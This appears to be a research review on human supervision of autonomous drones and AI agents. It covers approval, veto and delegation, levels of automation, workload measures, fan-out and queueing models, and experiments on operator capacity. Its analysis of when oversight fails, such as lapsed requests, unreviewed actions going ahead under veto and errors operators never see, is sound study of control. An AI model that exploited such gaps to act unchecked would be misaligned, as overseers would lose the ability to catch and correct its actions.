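# Human-machine teaming and the economy of force problem in overseeing autonomous systems

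## Economy of force and the cost of human oversight

Human-machine teaming is the use of autonomous machines and AI software alongside people who direct them, monitor them or use their results. *How modern militaries are leveraging AI* (2023), a report from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, defines such a team as having four elements: the people, the machines, the interactions between them, and the interfaces, such as displays, through which they interact. Armed forces hope that these teams will let a limited number of people do more work and free them for the most important tasks. In the "loyal wingman" design, for instance, one pilot directs a handful of relatively cheap uncrewed aircraft that can fly ahead of the pilot's own. The number of aircraft one pilot can direct depends on how much attention each additional one takes.

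In a hypothetical case, an operator (the person who directs, approves or watches over one or more autonomous machines) has six drones searching a coast for smugglers' boats. When a drone detects a boat, it sends a request to leave its search path and follow. The request lapses after 60 seconds because the boat is then out of camera range. A proper check takes 25 seconds, during which the operator looks at the video, compares the boat's position with known fishing traffic and reads the drone's fuel state. If four requests arrive within ten seconds, the operator can finish only two checks in time. A third would end 75 seconds after the first request arrived, and by then all four would have lapsed. The operator must therefore let two boats go, check faster and less carefully, or approve requests without looking.

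Averaged over the morning, this operator's workload is manageable. If each of the six drones sends one request every five minutes, checking them takes 150 seconds out of every 300, or half the operator's time. Problems arise when requests that cannot wait arrive together.

### A principle of war applied to attention

The U.S. Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2022), a manual on how the Army fights, lists nine principles of war, which derive from the writings of the British officer J.F.C. Fuller a century ago. One of them, mass, means bringing all the elements of combat power to bear together on a decisive point. Another, economy of force, means giving secondary tasks the least strength that will do, so that the commander can concentrate the rest where it decides the outcome. The manual calls economy of force "a reciprocal of mass". Commanders seldom have enough combat power to outmatch the enemy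 everywhere, so they must deliberately accept risk in some places, for example with a thin defense or a delaying action, to be much stronger in others. These definitions come from the 2022 edition; the Army published a new edition in March 2025, as Maxwell (2025) noted in *Army FM 3-0 (March 2025)*.

An operator's attention is a scarce force in much the same sense. Every machine action that needs a person uses some of it, leaving less for the requests that matter most. A commander who thins out one sector knowingly accepts the risk that the enemy may break through there. Oversight involves the same kind of choice, though discussions of it tend to leave this vague. Somebody who lets a machine take certain actions unchecked accepts a risk in those actions, and somebody who insists on checking everything also accepts a risk, but it falls wherever the operator happens not to be looking.

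This is only an analogy. "Economy of force" is not a standard term in human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment, and attention differs from troops in important ways. A commander can split a battalion, but an operator mostly has to shift attention from one machine to the next. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) reviewed the research for the US Army and found consistent evidence that people respond more slowly and make more mistakes just after switching tasks, though some evidence suggests that a cue or a moment to prepare reduces the effect. In one simulated game with teams of robots, switching added several seconds to players' responses. If the coast operator loses five seconds between drones, two checks take 55 seconds of the one-minute window. The operator also can't save attention from a quiet hour for the next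 burst.

### Approval, veto and delegation

Researchers call it supervisory control when a person starts a machine, watches it and steps in when necessary. Chen and colleagues, following the engineer Thomas Sheridan, divide the supervisor's job into five roles, usually in this order: planning the task, instructing the machine, monitoring it, intervening if something goes wrong, and learning from the result. Oversight arrangements differ largely in which of these roles takes up the supervisor's attention.

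Under *approval*, the machine acts only after a person agrees. This is also called "human in the loop" or, in aviation research, "management by consent". Under *veto*, the machine acts unless a person stops it, which is also called "human on the loop" or "management by exception". Under *delegation*, a person sets a goal and limits in advance, and the machine acts within them without asking.

In the coastal example, suppose the operator reaches two of the four requests in time. Under approval, the system does not follow the other two boats, while under veto it pursues them without a human check. The operator does the same work in both cases, and the arrangement determines only what happens to the requests the operator doesn't reach. Approval is therefore attractive where a wrong action would do more harm than a missed one, and veto is attractive where the reverse is true.

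Delegation would have removed the four requests. Before launch, the operator could have told the drones to follow any boat under ten meters long that moves faster than 20 knots, to stay inside the search zone and to keep a third of their fuel. The operator would then spend that attention on planning, when nothing is about to expire. But a badly chosen limit would cause the same mistake on all six drones, and somebody would still have to notice it. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that the need for monitoring and intervening depends on how good the planning and instructions were.

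People who work with automation prefer different kinds of oversight in different situations. In a 1998 survey by Olson and Sarter, reviewed by Chen and colleagues, most airline pilots preferred approval in normal conditions because it gave them more control. They preferred veto when they were short of time or heavily loaded, and when the task was very complex or not very critical. Preferring veto for less critical tasks makes sense, since a low-stakes action hardly needs a pilot's scrutiny. The preference under time pressure is more problematic, because a veto is useful only to someone who has time to use it.

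### Stages and levels of automation

The vocabulary for describing how much a machine does comes from research on underwater vehicles whose cameras and mechanical arms a person controls from a distance. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied how the person's role changes as the computer takes over more of the job. Their ten-step scale runs from fully manual work to a computer that acts regardless of human input.

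Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) added a second dimension in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They separated four stages at which a machine can take over from a person: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different level. The ten levels below, paraphrased from Chen and colleagues' version, apply to the third stage, choosing an action.

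| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person decides and acts without help |
| 2 | The computer offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | The computer suggests one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer allows a limited time for a veto, then acts |
| 7 | The computer acts, then informs the person as necessary |
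| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if its program so determines |
| 10 | The computer decides and acts alone, and ignores the person |

Approval is level 5 and veto is level 6. Delegation has no level of its own because the scale describes a single decision, while delegation covers a whole class of decisions in advance. Within its limits, a delegated machine works at level 7 or above. Researchers do not always classify these arrangements the same way. Chen and colleagues place the "management by consent" of one drone experiment anywhere from level 3 to level 5, so two studies of approval may have tested rather different levels of automation.

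An approval rule covers only one of the four stages. The coast drones point their own cameras (gathering), decide that a shape is a boat and not a wave (analyzing), and fly the pursuit themselves (carrying out). The operator is involved only in the choice of action, and judges it largely from what the first two stages have put on the screen. If the software mistakes a boat for a wave, the operator receives no request to approve. The phrase "a human in the loop" therefore leaves out how much the machine does at the other stages. Researchers use the phrase *degree of automation* for how much of a task the machine does overall, counting both how far it goes from sensing to acting and how much it does at each stage.

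Parasuraman and colleagues based their model on the observation that automation changes the work people do as well as replacing some of it. At level 10, as Chen and colleagues point out, the supervisor can only watch, and people who only watch become complacent and make mistakes.

### Measuring workload

Workload is the demand that a task puts on a person's limited attention and effort. Hart (2006), in *NASA-Task Load Index (NASA-TLX); 20 Years Later*, describes it as the burden that accomplishing the mission places on the operator, and remarks that nobody would need the concept if people could do everything expected of them quickly, accurately and reliably. Researchers measure workload by asking people to rate it, recording bodily signals such as heart activity, or adding a second task and seeing how much performance on that task suffers.

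The best-known rating method is the NASA Task Load Index, which Sandra Hart developed at the agency's Ames Research Center in the 1980s and which NASA now calls the gold standard for subjective workload. An operator rates a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. The scales do not count equally. The operator also goes through all 15 possible pairs of the six and picks, for each pair, the one that has more to do with workload as he or she understands it. The number of times a scale wins becomes its weight, and the overall score is the weighted average:

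overall workload = (sum of each rating × its weight) ÷ 15

Suppose the coast operator rates time pressure at 90 out of 100, mental demand at 70, effort at 60, performance at 50 (a higher number here means a worse result), frustration at 40 and physical demand at 10. If the weights in that order are 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, the weighted score is 70. The plain average of the six ratings is 53. Many researchers skip the weighting and use the plain average. Hart surveyed 550 studies that used or reviewed the index and found 29 that compared the two versions, but their results differed on which is more sensitive.

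A score of 70 on the NASA Task Load Index does not show whether an operator is overloaded. Hart wrote that the field was still a long way from a useful "redline", a point above which workload is too high whatever the task. People rate a task partly by comparison with what they did just before, and some do not use the whole scale. The index is therefore much more useful for comparing two designs within one experiment than for comparing scores from different experiments.

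Workload can also diverge from performance. An operator may do a hard task well, but under strain that nobody could sustain for a full shift. A monitoring job that looks like no work at all can produce very high workload ratings, because staying alert through boredom takes effort. Removing every request from the coast operator's screen therefore may not make the shift easier.

### Measuring situation awareness

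Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. These are the three levels of psychologist Mica Endsley's model. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (2023), an article for people who test military equipment, illustrates them with an air traffic controller, who perceives where each aircraft is, comprehends where it is headed and how the weather affects it, and projects whether its path will cross another's. A failure at any level can lead to a near miss.

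Query measures test this knowledge directly. The experimenter pauses the exercise, asks questions and compares the answers with what was true at that moment. For the coast operator, the questions might be which drone is lowest on fuel, which boat is not behaving like a fishing boat, and which drone will need attention next. Other methods infer awareness from behavior, such as how quickly an operator reacts to an important event, or rely on ratings by an observer or the operators.

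Self-ratings are the easiest to collect and the least trustworthy, because people do not know what they have missed. The most popular self-rating scale, the Situational Awareness Rating Technique, includes questions about demands on attention, and critics say that it largely measures workload. Endsley's 2020 review of many studies suggested that its scores do not predict performance on query measures. Pausing the action is simple in a simulator but much harder in a realistic military exercise, so field tests often use the weaker methods.

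High awareness makes a good decision more likely but does not guarantee one, and an operator who understands very little can still get a good result by luck. Awareness also has no fixed relation to workload. Hart found that the two rose together in some studies, moved in opposite directions in others, and showed no relation in the rest. Automation can also reduce awareness. In an experiment Endsley reported in 1995, operators who monitored a fully automated system understood the situation less well than operators who worked with partial automation or none.

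### What oversight costs and what it buys

A required check takes time and effort that the operator could have spent noticing or deciding something else. It also limits fan-out, the number of machines one person can direct at an acceptable level of performance. But it may stop wrong actions and keep the operator familiar enough with events to take over when a machine fails. The check also keeps a person accountable for the result, which matters most with weapons, where US policy calls for human judgment over the use of force.

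The time spent on oversight has to be weighed against the mistakes it prevents. The six coast drones send 72 requests an hour, and checking them all takes 30 minutes. If the software is wrong once in 50 requests, that half hour can prevent at most one or two mistaken pursuits, and only if the operator spots them. This is a poor use of the operator's time if a mistake only means that a drone wastes fuel following a fishing boat, but it might be a very good one if the requests were for permission to fire.

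Mathematical models show where an operator's limits must lie if the assumptions hold. Laboratory experiments show whether changing one feature, such as replacing approval with a veto, changes what people do. Field trials show whether such results also apply to real machines in real conditions. Records of systems in use show how many people the work takes, and accident investigations show in detail how oversight fails, but not how often.

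## Mathematical models of an operator's capacity and accuracy

Models of capacity start from how long a machine can run unattended and how long a person needs to set it going again. Models of accuracy estimate whether the person's judgment improves on what the machine would have done alone. Researchers have mostly developed the two kinds of model separately, although an operator who is short of time is likely to be less accurate.

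### Fan-out

Neglect time is how long an operator can leave a machine alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to bring it back. Suppose a survey drone flies well for 270 seconds and then needs 30 seconds of attention. One cycle lasts 300 seconds, so the drone takes up a tenth of the operator's time, and ten such drones would take up all of it. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, call this tenth the robot's "attention demand" and define fan-out as one divided by it:

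fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) ÷ interaction time = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

In the second form of the formula, the 1 represents the first drone. While that drone flies unattended for 270 seconds, the operator can serve nine others for 30 seconds each.

This formula counts a drone as useful while the operator is working on it, but sometimes it isn't. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, therefore replaced the numerator with activity time, which is how long a robot makes progress after each command. A car's activity time includes the interaction because the car keeps moving while the driver steers, but a factory robot stands idle during setup, so only the time it runs alone counts. If the survey drone makes no progress while the operator replans its route, fan-out is 270 ÷ 30, or nine instead of ten.

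A designer can raise fan-out by lengthening neglect time or shortening interaction time, but an improvement in either measure does not always mean a better system. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle, so its neglect time rises even though it gets less done. A smarter robot may run alone for hours but need instructions in formal logic that take so long to write that the operator has less free time than before.

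To test the formula, Olsen and Wood had students race to search simulated mazes with up to 18 robots. One type of robot stopped at the first obstacle, another bounced off, and the most capable planned a path around obstacles within its sensor range. All three types had the same controls. In the first contest, the average number of robots active at once was 1.5 for the first type, 2.9 for the second and 5.1 for the third, and activity time rose in nearly the same proportion. Interaction time, calculated by dividing activity time by the number of active robots, therefore hardly differed between the three types.

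The contest supports the formula less than it seems to, because nobody measured interaction time directly. The average number of active robots must equal the rate of commands multiplied by how long each command keeps a robot active, regardless of what the operator is thinking. The contest showed that people issued commands at about the same pace to clever and simple robots, so they could run larger teams when the robots stayed active longer. This pattern did not always hold. When the maze no longer fitted on the screen, the simplest robots took more effort per command than the others did.

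Interaction time probably also depends on the size of the team. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan as a command. Choosing gets harder as the team grows, and they suspect that understanding each new situation is the real limit on fan-out.

Designers still use the formula. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, applied it to decide how many drones to give each pilot in a study. In pilot tests, each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of the interactions were takeoffs, which took about five seconds, and the rest took 38 or 51 seconds on average, depending on the kind. These figures imply a fan-out of between nine and twelve.

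### Adding the time machines spend waiting

A team at its fan-out limit keeps the operator busy every second. According to Nehme and Cummings (2007) in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, this requires that the vehicles need help one after another and never at the same time, that the operator never sits idle while a vehicle needs attention, and that the operator always picks the right vehicle to help. In practice, none of these conditions holds for long, so vehicles have to wait for the operator's attention.

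Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, separated the waiting by its cause. An aircraft waits during the interaction itself, while the operator reorients, works out the problem and sends a solution. It waits in a queue while the operator deals with another aircraft. And it waits when the operator has lost situation awareness and does not realize that it needs help. The reorientation wait already forms part of interaction time, so their equation adds only the other two:

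fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queue wait + wait from lost awareness) + 1

If the survey drones in the example wait 60 seconds on average, fan-out falls from ten to 270 ÷ 90 + 1, or four.

Cummings and Mitchell added measured waits to the equation. They asked 12 people, most of them with military or piloting experience, to supervise four simulated aircraft on a mission to destroy air defenses. Depending on the group, the software offered a table of the schedule, a graphical timeline, a timeline with recommendations, or automatic arming and firing that the operator had 30 seconds to veto. Including the waits cut predicted capacity by 36% to 67% in the busier sessions. Capacity fell by 36% even with the veto version, which should have removed most of the queuing, because operators failed to notice that an aircraft needed a new plan. Lost awareness accounted for 72% of all waiting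 in the busier sessions and 63% in the quieter ones.

The recommendations did not help as intended. Operators who received them kept trying to smooth out future busy periods and lost track of the present. Long queues then built up late in the mission. But only three people used each version of the software, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

The equation also treats a machine's waiting time as if it used up the operator's time. If each drone runs for 270 seconds, waits for 60 and needs 30 seconds of attention, the equation gives a limit of four drones, even though four drones would occupy the operator for only 120 seconds out of every 360. Some of the remaining time is of no use to an operator who has not noticed a problem. But time spent waiting in a queue also depends on the number of machines, so a 60-second wait measured with ten drones would be shorter with four.

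In *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, Crandall and Cummings (2007) had 12 people retrieve objects from a maze with two, four, six or eight simulated robots. Teams did best with four to six robots. The researchers then checked whether measurements from a single team size could have predicted that result. The original formula gave higher estimates when the measurements came from larger teams. Neglect time was supposed to be a property of the robot, but it turned out to depend on the operator, because people with only two robots kept interrupting them when they could have carried on alone. The version with waiting times gave nearly the same estimate whichever team size was measured, but the estimate was too low, even though Cummings and Mitchell had offered their equation as an upper limit and not a forecast.

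The expected rise in interaction time with team size did not appear in this experiment either. Interactions were about two seconds shorter with eight robots than with two, perhaps because busier operators made fewer unnecessary adjustments.

### Approvals as a queue

The fan-out model fits a machine that drifts off course and needs correction. Approving a machine's actions is a slightly different problem, because a machine that is working well may still need an answer by a deadline. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, deals with this problem more directly.

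Suppose each machine sends a request once every 10 minutes on average, a judgment takes 20 seconds on average, and a request lapses after 60 seconds. Thirty judgments would fill the operator's 10 minutes, so simple division gives a limit of 30 machines. The simplest random queue, which mathematicians call M/M/1, has a single server, arrivals at random moments and service times that vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. Here the operator is the server and takes requests in order of arrival. Utilization is the share of the operator's time that these tasks take up, and delay runs from the moment a request arrives until the operator has answered it:

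utilization = number of machines × 20 ÷ 600

mean delay = 20 seconds ÷ (1 − utilization)

share of answers too late = e^(−60 ÷ mean delay)

| Machines | Utilization | Mean delay | Answers too late | Too late if the operator skips lapsed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 30 s | 14% | 12% |
| 20 | 67% | 60 s | 37% | 24% |
| 28 | 93% | 300 s | 82% | 37% |

The fourth column describes an operator who works through every request in order, including those that have already lapsed. The last column describes an operator whose screen removes lapsed requests. This operator does much better at high load because they waste no time starting on lapsed requests. With 28 machines, this simple change to the display would more than halve the number of late answers.

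Delay grows faster than the number of machines because a backlog can shrink only in the operator's spare time. Going from 20 machines to 28 increases requests by 40% but cuts the operator's spare time from a third of the total to a fifteenth, so the mean delay becomes five times as long, reaching 300 seconds. Adding one more machine would double the delay to 600 seconds, whereas going from 10 machines to 11 adds less than two seconds.

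Average utilization can therefore be low even when service is poor. The coast operator in the earlier example was free half the time, but if checks average 25 seconds and vary in length, the same formulas show that 30% of requests would miss a 60-second limit. *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a study of robots that learn tasks with occasional human help, estimates that one operator shared among ten robots would have an average utilization of 8.5% to 30.8%, depending on the task, but warns that such averages put no bound on simultaneous alerts or waiting times.

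The same mathematics now appears in work on software agents, AI programs that carry out multistep tasks. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing such agents, uses a queue with one or more operators to model the cases that agents refer to people. An organization must therefore decide how many people to employ when it writes the rule for which cases go to a person. Under this framework, oversight is too slow if the expected wait is longer than the time in which someone could still undo the action, and an action that no operator can review in time counts as denied. A test based on the expected wait is rather lenient, though. With 20 machines, the average time in line before the operator begins is 40 seconds, well within the 60-second limit, but 37% of answers are still too late.

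Each request can also delay the others. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. A question that an agent could have settled by itself may hold up one that only the person can answer, so the right choice for one agent depends on what the others need. Surprisingly, giving an agent more work that it can do without an answer may lead it to ask sooner, which increases the demand on the person. Presumably, asking early does little harm to an agent that has other work to do while it waits.

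Sharing requests between operators reduces delay without reducing the work. Two operators who each oversee 20 machines have a mean delay of 60 seconds. If they share a single queue for all 40 machines, the several-operator formula in *SARC* gives a mean delay of 36 seconds, because neither operator sits idle while requests wait for the other. This works only if either operator can judge any request without first learning the situation. The order of service also matters. In the simulations of *Scheduling for Humans in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, robots surveyed an area much faster when the operator prioritized the tasks that would return robots to autonomous work soonest, rather than handling tasks in order of arrival.

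Operators save more time with commands that take the same effort regardless of group size. Suppose an operator spends two minutes every 20 minutes setting or renewing a goal and limits for a whole group. This takes 10% of the operator's time whether the group has 10 machines or 100. If each machine also needs 20 seconds of individual help every 100 minutes, 28 machines bring utilization to 19%, compared with 93% under approval. The time spent on individual help still grows with the group, so with these figures the limit is 270 machines, compared with 30 under approval. Operators may create such groups themselves. Nehme and Cummings give the example of someone who mentally divides vehicles into coastal and inland groups to make them easier to manage.

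The advantage of a group command depends on how independent the machines are. Ten aircraft that must avoid each other's airspace form 45 pairs, and 20 form 190, so an operator who has to resolve conflicts between them could face work that grows faster than the number of aircraft. Commanding them as a group saves the operator attention only if the software handles those conflicts.

### When a check is worth making

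A check that arrives in time may still do more harm than good, because reviewers reject some right actions along with the wrong ones. It pays when

wrong actions stopped × cost of a wrong action > right actions blocked × cost of blocking a right one

If a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 95% of them right, and a human reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones but rejects 5% of the right ones, the reviewer will on average stop 35 of the 50 wrong recommendations and block 47.5 of the 950 right ones. The review therefore causes more errors than it prevents, and it is worthwhile only if acting on a wrong recommendation does at least about 1.4 times as much harm as blocking a right one. At 20 seconds each, the 1,000 checks also take more than five and a half hours.

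Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 95% of them are right. A hurried reviewer who catches 30% of the wrong recommendations and rejects 5% of the right ones stops 15 wrong actions and blocks 47.5 right ones on average. This review is worthwhile only if a wrong action does at least 3.2 times as much harm as blocking a right one. The required ratio rises as the machine becomes more accurate. If the machine is right 99% of the time, a careful reviewer who catches 70% of the wrong recommendations and rejects 5% of the right ones stops seven wrong actions and blocks 49.5 right ones, so the ratio is 7.1. For the hurried reviewer, it is 16.5. A reviewer who was useful with an early version of the software can therefore do more harm than good after an upgrade, even if they are just as good at the job.

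The reviewer may still be worth keeping if they become more reluctant to reject recommendations. Signal detection theory, a standard account of how people and instruments tell a signal from noise, separates the ability to distinguish two things from the threshold for choosing one over the other. Under the theory's usual assumptions, the careful reviewer could raise the threshold for rejection until only 1% of right recommendations fail the check, and would then catch about 44% of the wrong ones. Over 1,000 recommendations from the machine that is 95% right, this would stop about 22 wrong actions and block 9.5 right ones, so the check would be worthwhile even if both mistakes were equally harmful.

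The best threshold follows from a rule that Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, use for human decisions. Applied to a reviewer, it is to reject only when the evidence is more likely under "wrong" than under "right" by at least this factor:

(share right ÷ share wrong) × (cost of blocking a right action ÷ cost of allowing a wrong one)

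If a machine is right 95% of the time and both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a reviewer should reject an action only when the evidence is more than 19 times as likely to appear if the action is wrong as if it is correct. If allowing a wrong action does 19 times as much harm as blocking a correct one, this factor falls to 1, and the reviewer should reject whenever the evidence points even slightly to an error. Reviewers therefore need to know how reliable the machine is and how harmful each mistake would be, which an instruction to "check carefully" leaves out.

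The queue and the check can be put together. Suppose an operator has 28 machines, skips lapsed requests, and can either check carefully in 20 seconds or hurry and take 10. Assume that the hurried check catches 30% of errors and the careful one 70%, as above. Under approval a request that lapses does not go ahead, while under veto it does. For every 1,000 requests, of which 950 are right and 50 wrong, the result is:

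| Arrangement | Right actions that go ahead | Wrong actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Approval, careful | 570 | 9 |
| Approval, hurried | 873 | 34 |
| Veto, careful | 920 | 28 |
| Veto, hurried | 904 | 35 |

Under approval, hurrying lets through about 300 more right actions and 24 more wrong ones, so it is worthwhile unless a wrong action does more harm than missing about 12 right ones. Under veto, hurrying results in more wrong actions and fewer right ones. The hurried operator reviews nearly every request but misses more errors and blocks more right actions. The careful operator leaves some requests unreviewed, but these go ahead and most of them are right. These results depend on invented figures for how much accuracy falls with haste, and only experiments can supply real ones. Still, they suggest that the advice to an overloaded operator should depend on whether unreviewed requests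 are blocked or carried out.

### The operator's share in the outcome

If a machine is better than its reviewer, a rational reviewer will mostly follow it and so contribute little to the decision. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) proposed a measure of the person's causal responsibility, meaning their actual contribution to what happens rather than their job duties or legal liability.

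The measure uses entropy, a quantity from information theory that expresses uncertainty in bits. An outcome that could equally well go either way has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of zero. If Z is the final action and Y is the machine's classification, then

the person's share = H(Z given Y) ÷ H(Z)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the action, and H(Z given Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who already knows the machine's output. If the output settles everything, the person's share is zero. If it is no help in predicting the action, the share is 100%.

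Suppose a machine labels half of all objects as targets, and an operator decides whether to engage each one. If the operator follows the label 90% of the time, whether it is "target" or not, the operator's decision carries one bit of uncertainty, of which 0.47 bits remain once the label is known. The operator's share of the decision is therefore 47%. With 99% agreement, it drops to 8%. An operator who formally approves every engagement can thus have almost no influence on which objects the weapon attacks.

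Douer and Meyer calculated the share for an operator who knows how good the machine is and optimally combines its output with independent evidence. The share depends mainly on the relative sensitivity of the operator and the machine, meaning how well each can tell targets from other objects. If the machine is more than twice as sensitive as the operator, the operator's share falls below 20%, and beyond three times it is close to zero. When both are equally sensitive, the share ranges from 40% to 80% and is highest when both are poor. If the machine is three times as sensitive but its designers weigh false engagements against missed targets very differently from the operator, the share can rise from under 10% to between 40% and 50%, because the operator has good reason to disregard advice aimed at other goals.

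In their model, approval and veto give the same share. In both cases, the operator considers the same evidence and can overrule the machine. The only difference is whether carrying out the decision requires a button press. The shares are equal only because the model leaves out time. With 28 machines in the queue above, more than a third of all requests are handled differently under approval than under veto.

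Douer and Meyer then tested the predictions on 60 students, who sorted rectangles into "intact" and "defective" by their length. A red or green light showed an automated classifier's output. Without the classifier, half of the students had an expected accuracy of about 69%, and the other half, who had an easier version of the task, about 87%. Every student worked with two classifiers, one about 69% accurate and the other about 87%. In three of the four combinations of task version and classifier, the students' measured share was within 13 percentage points of the prediction.

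The exception was the weaker students with the better classifier. Their share should have been 12% but was 46%, because they trusted their own eyes too much. They and the classifier together performed worse than the classifier alone, so they would have done better to copy the light every time. This is the opposite of automation bias, in which people follow a machine instead of checking the other evidence. The students had up to 30 seconds for each rectangle and nothing else to attend to, so the experiment hardly tests decisions under pressure.

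A high share does not show that oversight is good. The weaker students had high shares because they overruled a machine that was more accurate than they were, and an operator who ignored the machine and tossed a coin would score 100%. The measure also depends on which cases are included. In an approval queue that contains only actions the machine recommends, the machine's output is always "act", so it does not help predict the operator's answer, and the formula gives 100% even for someone who approves nearly everything. A fair calculation has to include the cases that the machine never sent to the operator.

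### What the models leave out

Most of these models treat requests as independent. In the field, one event often causes several at once, as when a fleet of fishing boats leaves harbor or a lost radio link affects every drone. Such bursts make waits longer than the M/M/1 figures indicate. Waits are shorter when judgments vary less in length. If every judgment took exactly 20 seconds, the average wait in line with 28 machines would be 140 seconds instead of 280. The backlog would also stay shorter if each machine stopped after sending a request and sent nothing more until it got an answer.

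People's behavior also changes with load. An operator who sees a long queue will probably hurry, so judgment time and accuracy both fall as utilization rises. Operators with little to do interfere more, as the maze experiment showed. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier findings that performance suffers markedly above 70% utilization, which would mean stopping at seven drones in the example of the ten survey drones. The equations omit fatigue, boredom and learning, although a shift may last eight hours.

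Another simplification is to assume a single operator. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, in *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, found signs that operators who coordinate may have spare capacity that single-operator calculations miss. *Modeling multiple human operators in the supervisory control of heterogeneous unmanned vehicles* describes a simulation of three-person teams that reproduced an experiment's results under all four conditions tested. The simulation needs more data before anyone can rely on its predictions for new situations.

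Nehme and Cummings note that fan-out, a count of the machines one operator can handle, does not measure overall mission performance, and they describe a cost curve as an alternative. With too few aircraft the team misses targets, and with too many the cost of operating them outweighs what they add. The best number therefore lies in between and may be well below the most that one person could handle.

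The main remaining gap in the accuracy models is decision time. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) extends the responsibility measure from averages to single past events, such as an accident, and includes a measure of how reasonable the person's action was given the information available then. It does not model how long the decision took or how that time affected the person's readiness to follow the machine, and leaves both to future work.

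All the queueing calculations also start when a request arrives, so they leave out errors that never produce a request, such as a coast drone mistaking a boat for a wave. The operator can find such an error only by checking the video unprompted, and at 93% utilization has about four seconds a minute to do so.

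## Laboratory experiments on how many machines one person can oversee

Models show how delays grow as an operator runs out of spare time, but only experiments can show when people's decisions start to get worse. Researchers usually add simulated machines until the operator's performance drops.

Cummings and Guerlain (2007) had 42 US Navy personnel supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles. The missiles flew themselves, and the operator chose which ones to redirect when an urgent target appeared, while also working on a second task. With 16 missiles, operators performed significantly worse on three measures and knew less about the situation. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007) reviewed such experiments in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* and put one person's limit at 12 of these missiles. The limit could be as high as 15, because nobody tested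 the numbers between 12 and 16.

The results also supported the 70% limit on utilization that Cummings and Mitchell cite. The limit is easy to apply because anyone can calculate utilization from a log of the operator's tasks. At 70%, the operator has about 18 seconds a minute to look for problems that no machine has reported. But whether 70% is low enough depends on how long requests can wait. In the simple approval queue with 20-second judgments, an operator at 70% utilization takes 67 seconds on average to answer. As a result, 41% of answers come too late if requests lapse after 60 seconds, but almost none do if requests can wait ten minutes.

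Extra machines can make results worse even when nothing forces the operator to use them. Crandall and Cummings (2008), in *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, followed their small maze experiment with a larger one with 64 people. Operators gained a point for each object they retrieved and lost one for each vehicle still in the maze when time ran out. Without decision aids, they did best with four to six vehicles, as in the smaller experiment. Operators given eight vehicles could have left two parked and done as well as with six, but many did not, and on average they sent more than six into the maze in the first minute. Toward the end, they again sent in too many, then spent the last minute trying to get them out. Because operators misjudged their own limit, letting them choose the team size would not have solved the problem.

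### Approval, veto and the cost of mixing them

*Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, 2002) compared approval with veto and with manual control. Operators looked for targets with up to four simulated aircraft, and the software's advice was more reliable for some than for others. According to the review by Cummings and colleagues, approval produced the best performance, the highest ratings of situation awareness and the most trust. When the software was less reliable, trust fell as the number of aircraft rose, but improved when operators took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

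In Cummings and Mitchell's simulated attack on air defenses, which also involved four aircraft, the results favored veto. The two results may be compatible. Requiring approval does little harm when the operator has time to answer every request, and answering helps the operator keep up with events, but an overloaded operator delays the mission. However, Cummings and Mitchell's groups were so small that the difference could also be due to chance.

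Operators' workload also depends on how often the software asks for a decision. *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* reports an experiment in which software divided jobs among several vehicles and prompted the operator to consider new plans at one of three rates. Rapid prompting could overload operators and make the whole system perform worse. Performance was also poor where operators disagreed with the software about when to consider a new plan.

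Gloria Calhoun and colleagues at the US Air Force Research Laboratory ran a series of experiments on the related problem of how much to automate each of several tasks that one person oversees. Ruff and Calhoun (2013) summarize them in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*. In the simulation, operators assigned new photography jobs to drones, rerouted the drones to carry them out, and inspected the images. The first experiment compared three levels of automation for routing, with one drone and with three. Operators took longer at the high level because they spent time checking the software's imperfect routes.

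Calhoun's team then varied the automation of assignment and routing separately, setting each to either a low level, which left more choices to the operator, or a high one. Operators finished each task faster when both were at the same level. A follow-up with a heavier workload gave similar results on several tasks. Ruff and Calhoun attribute this to mode errors, in which a person acts on a false belief about what the automation is doing. For example, an operator who has just assigned drones by hand may forget that the software will choose the drones' routes.

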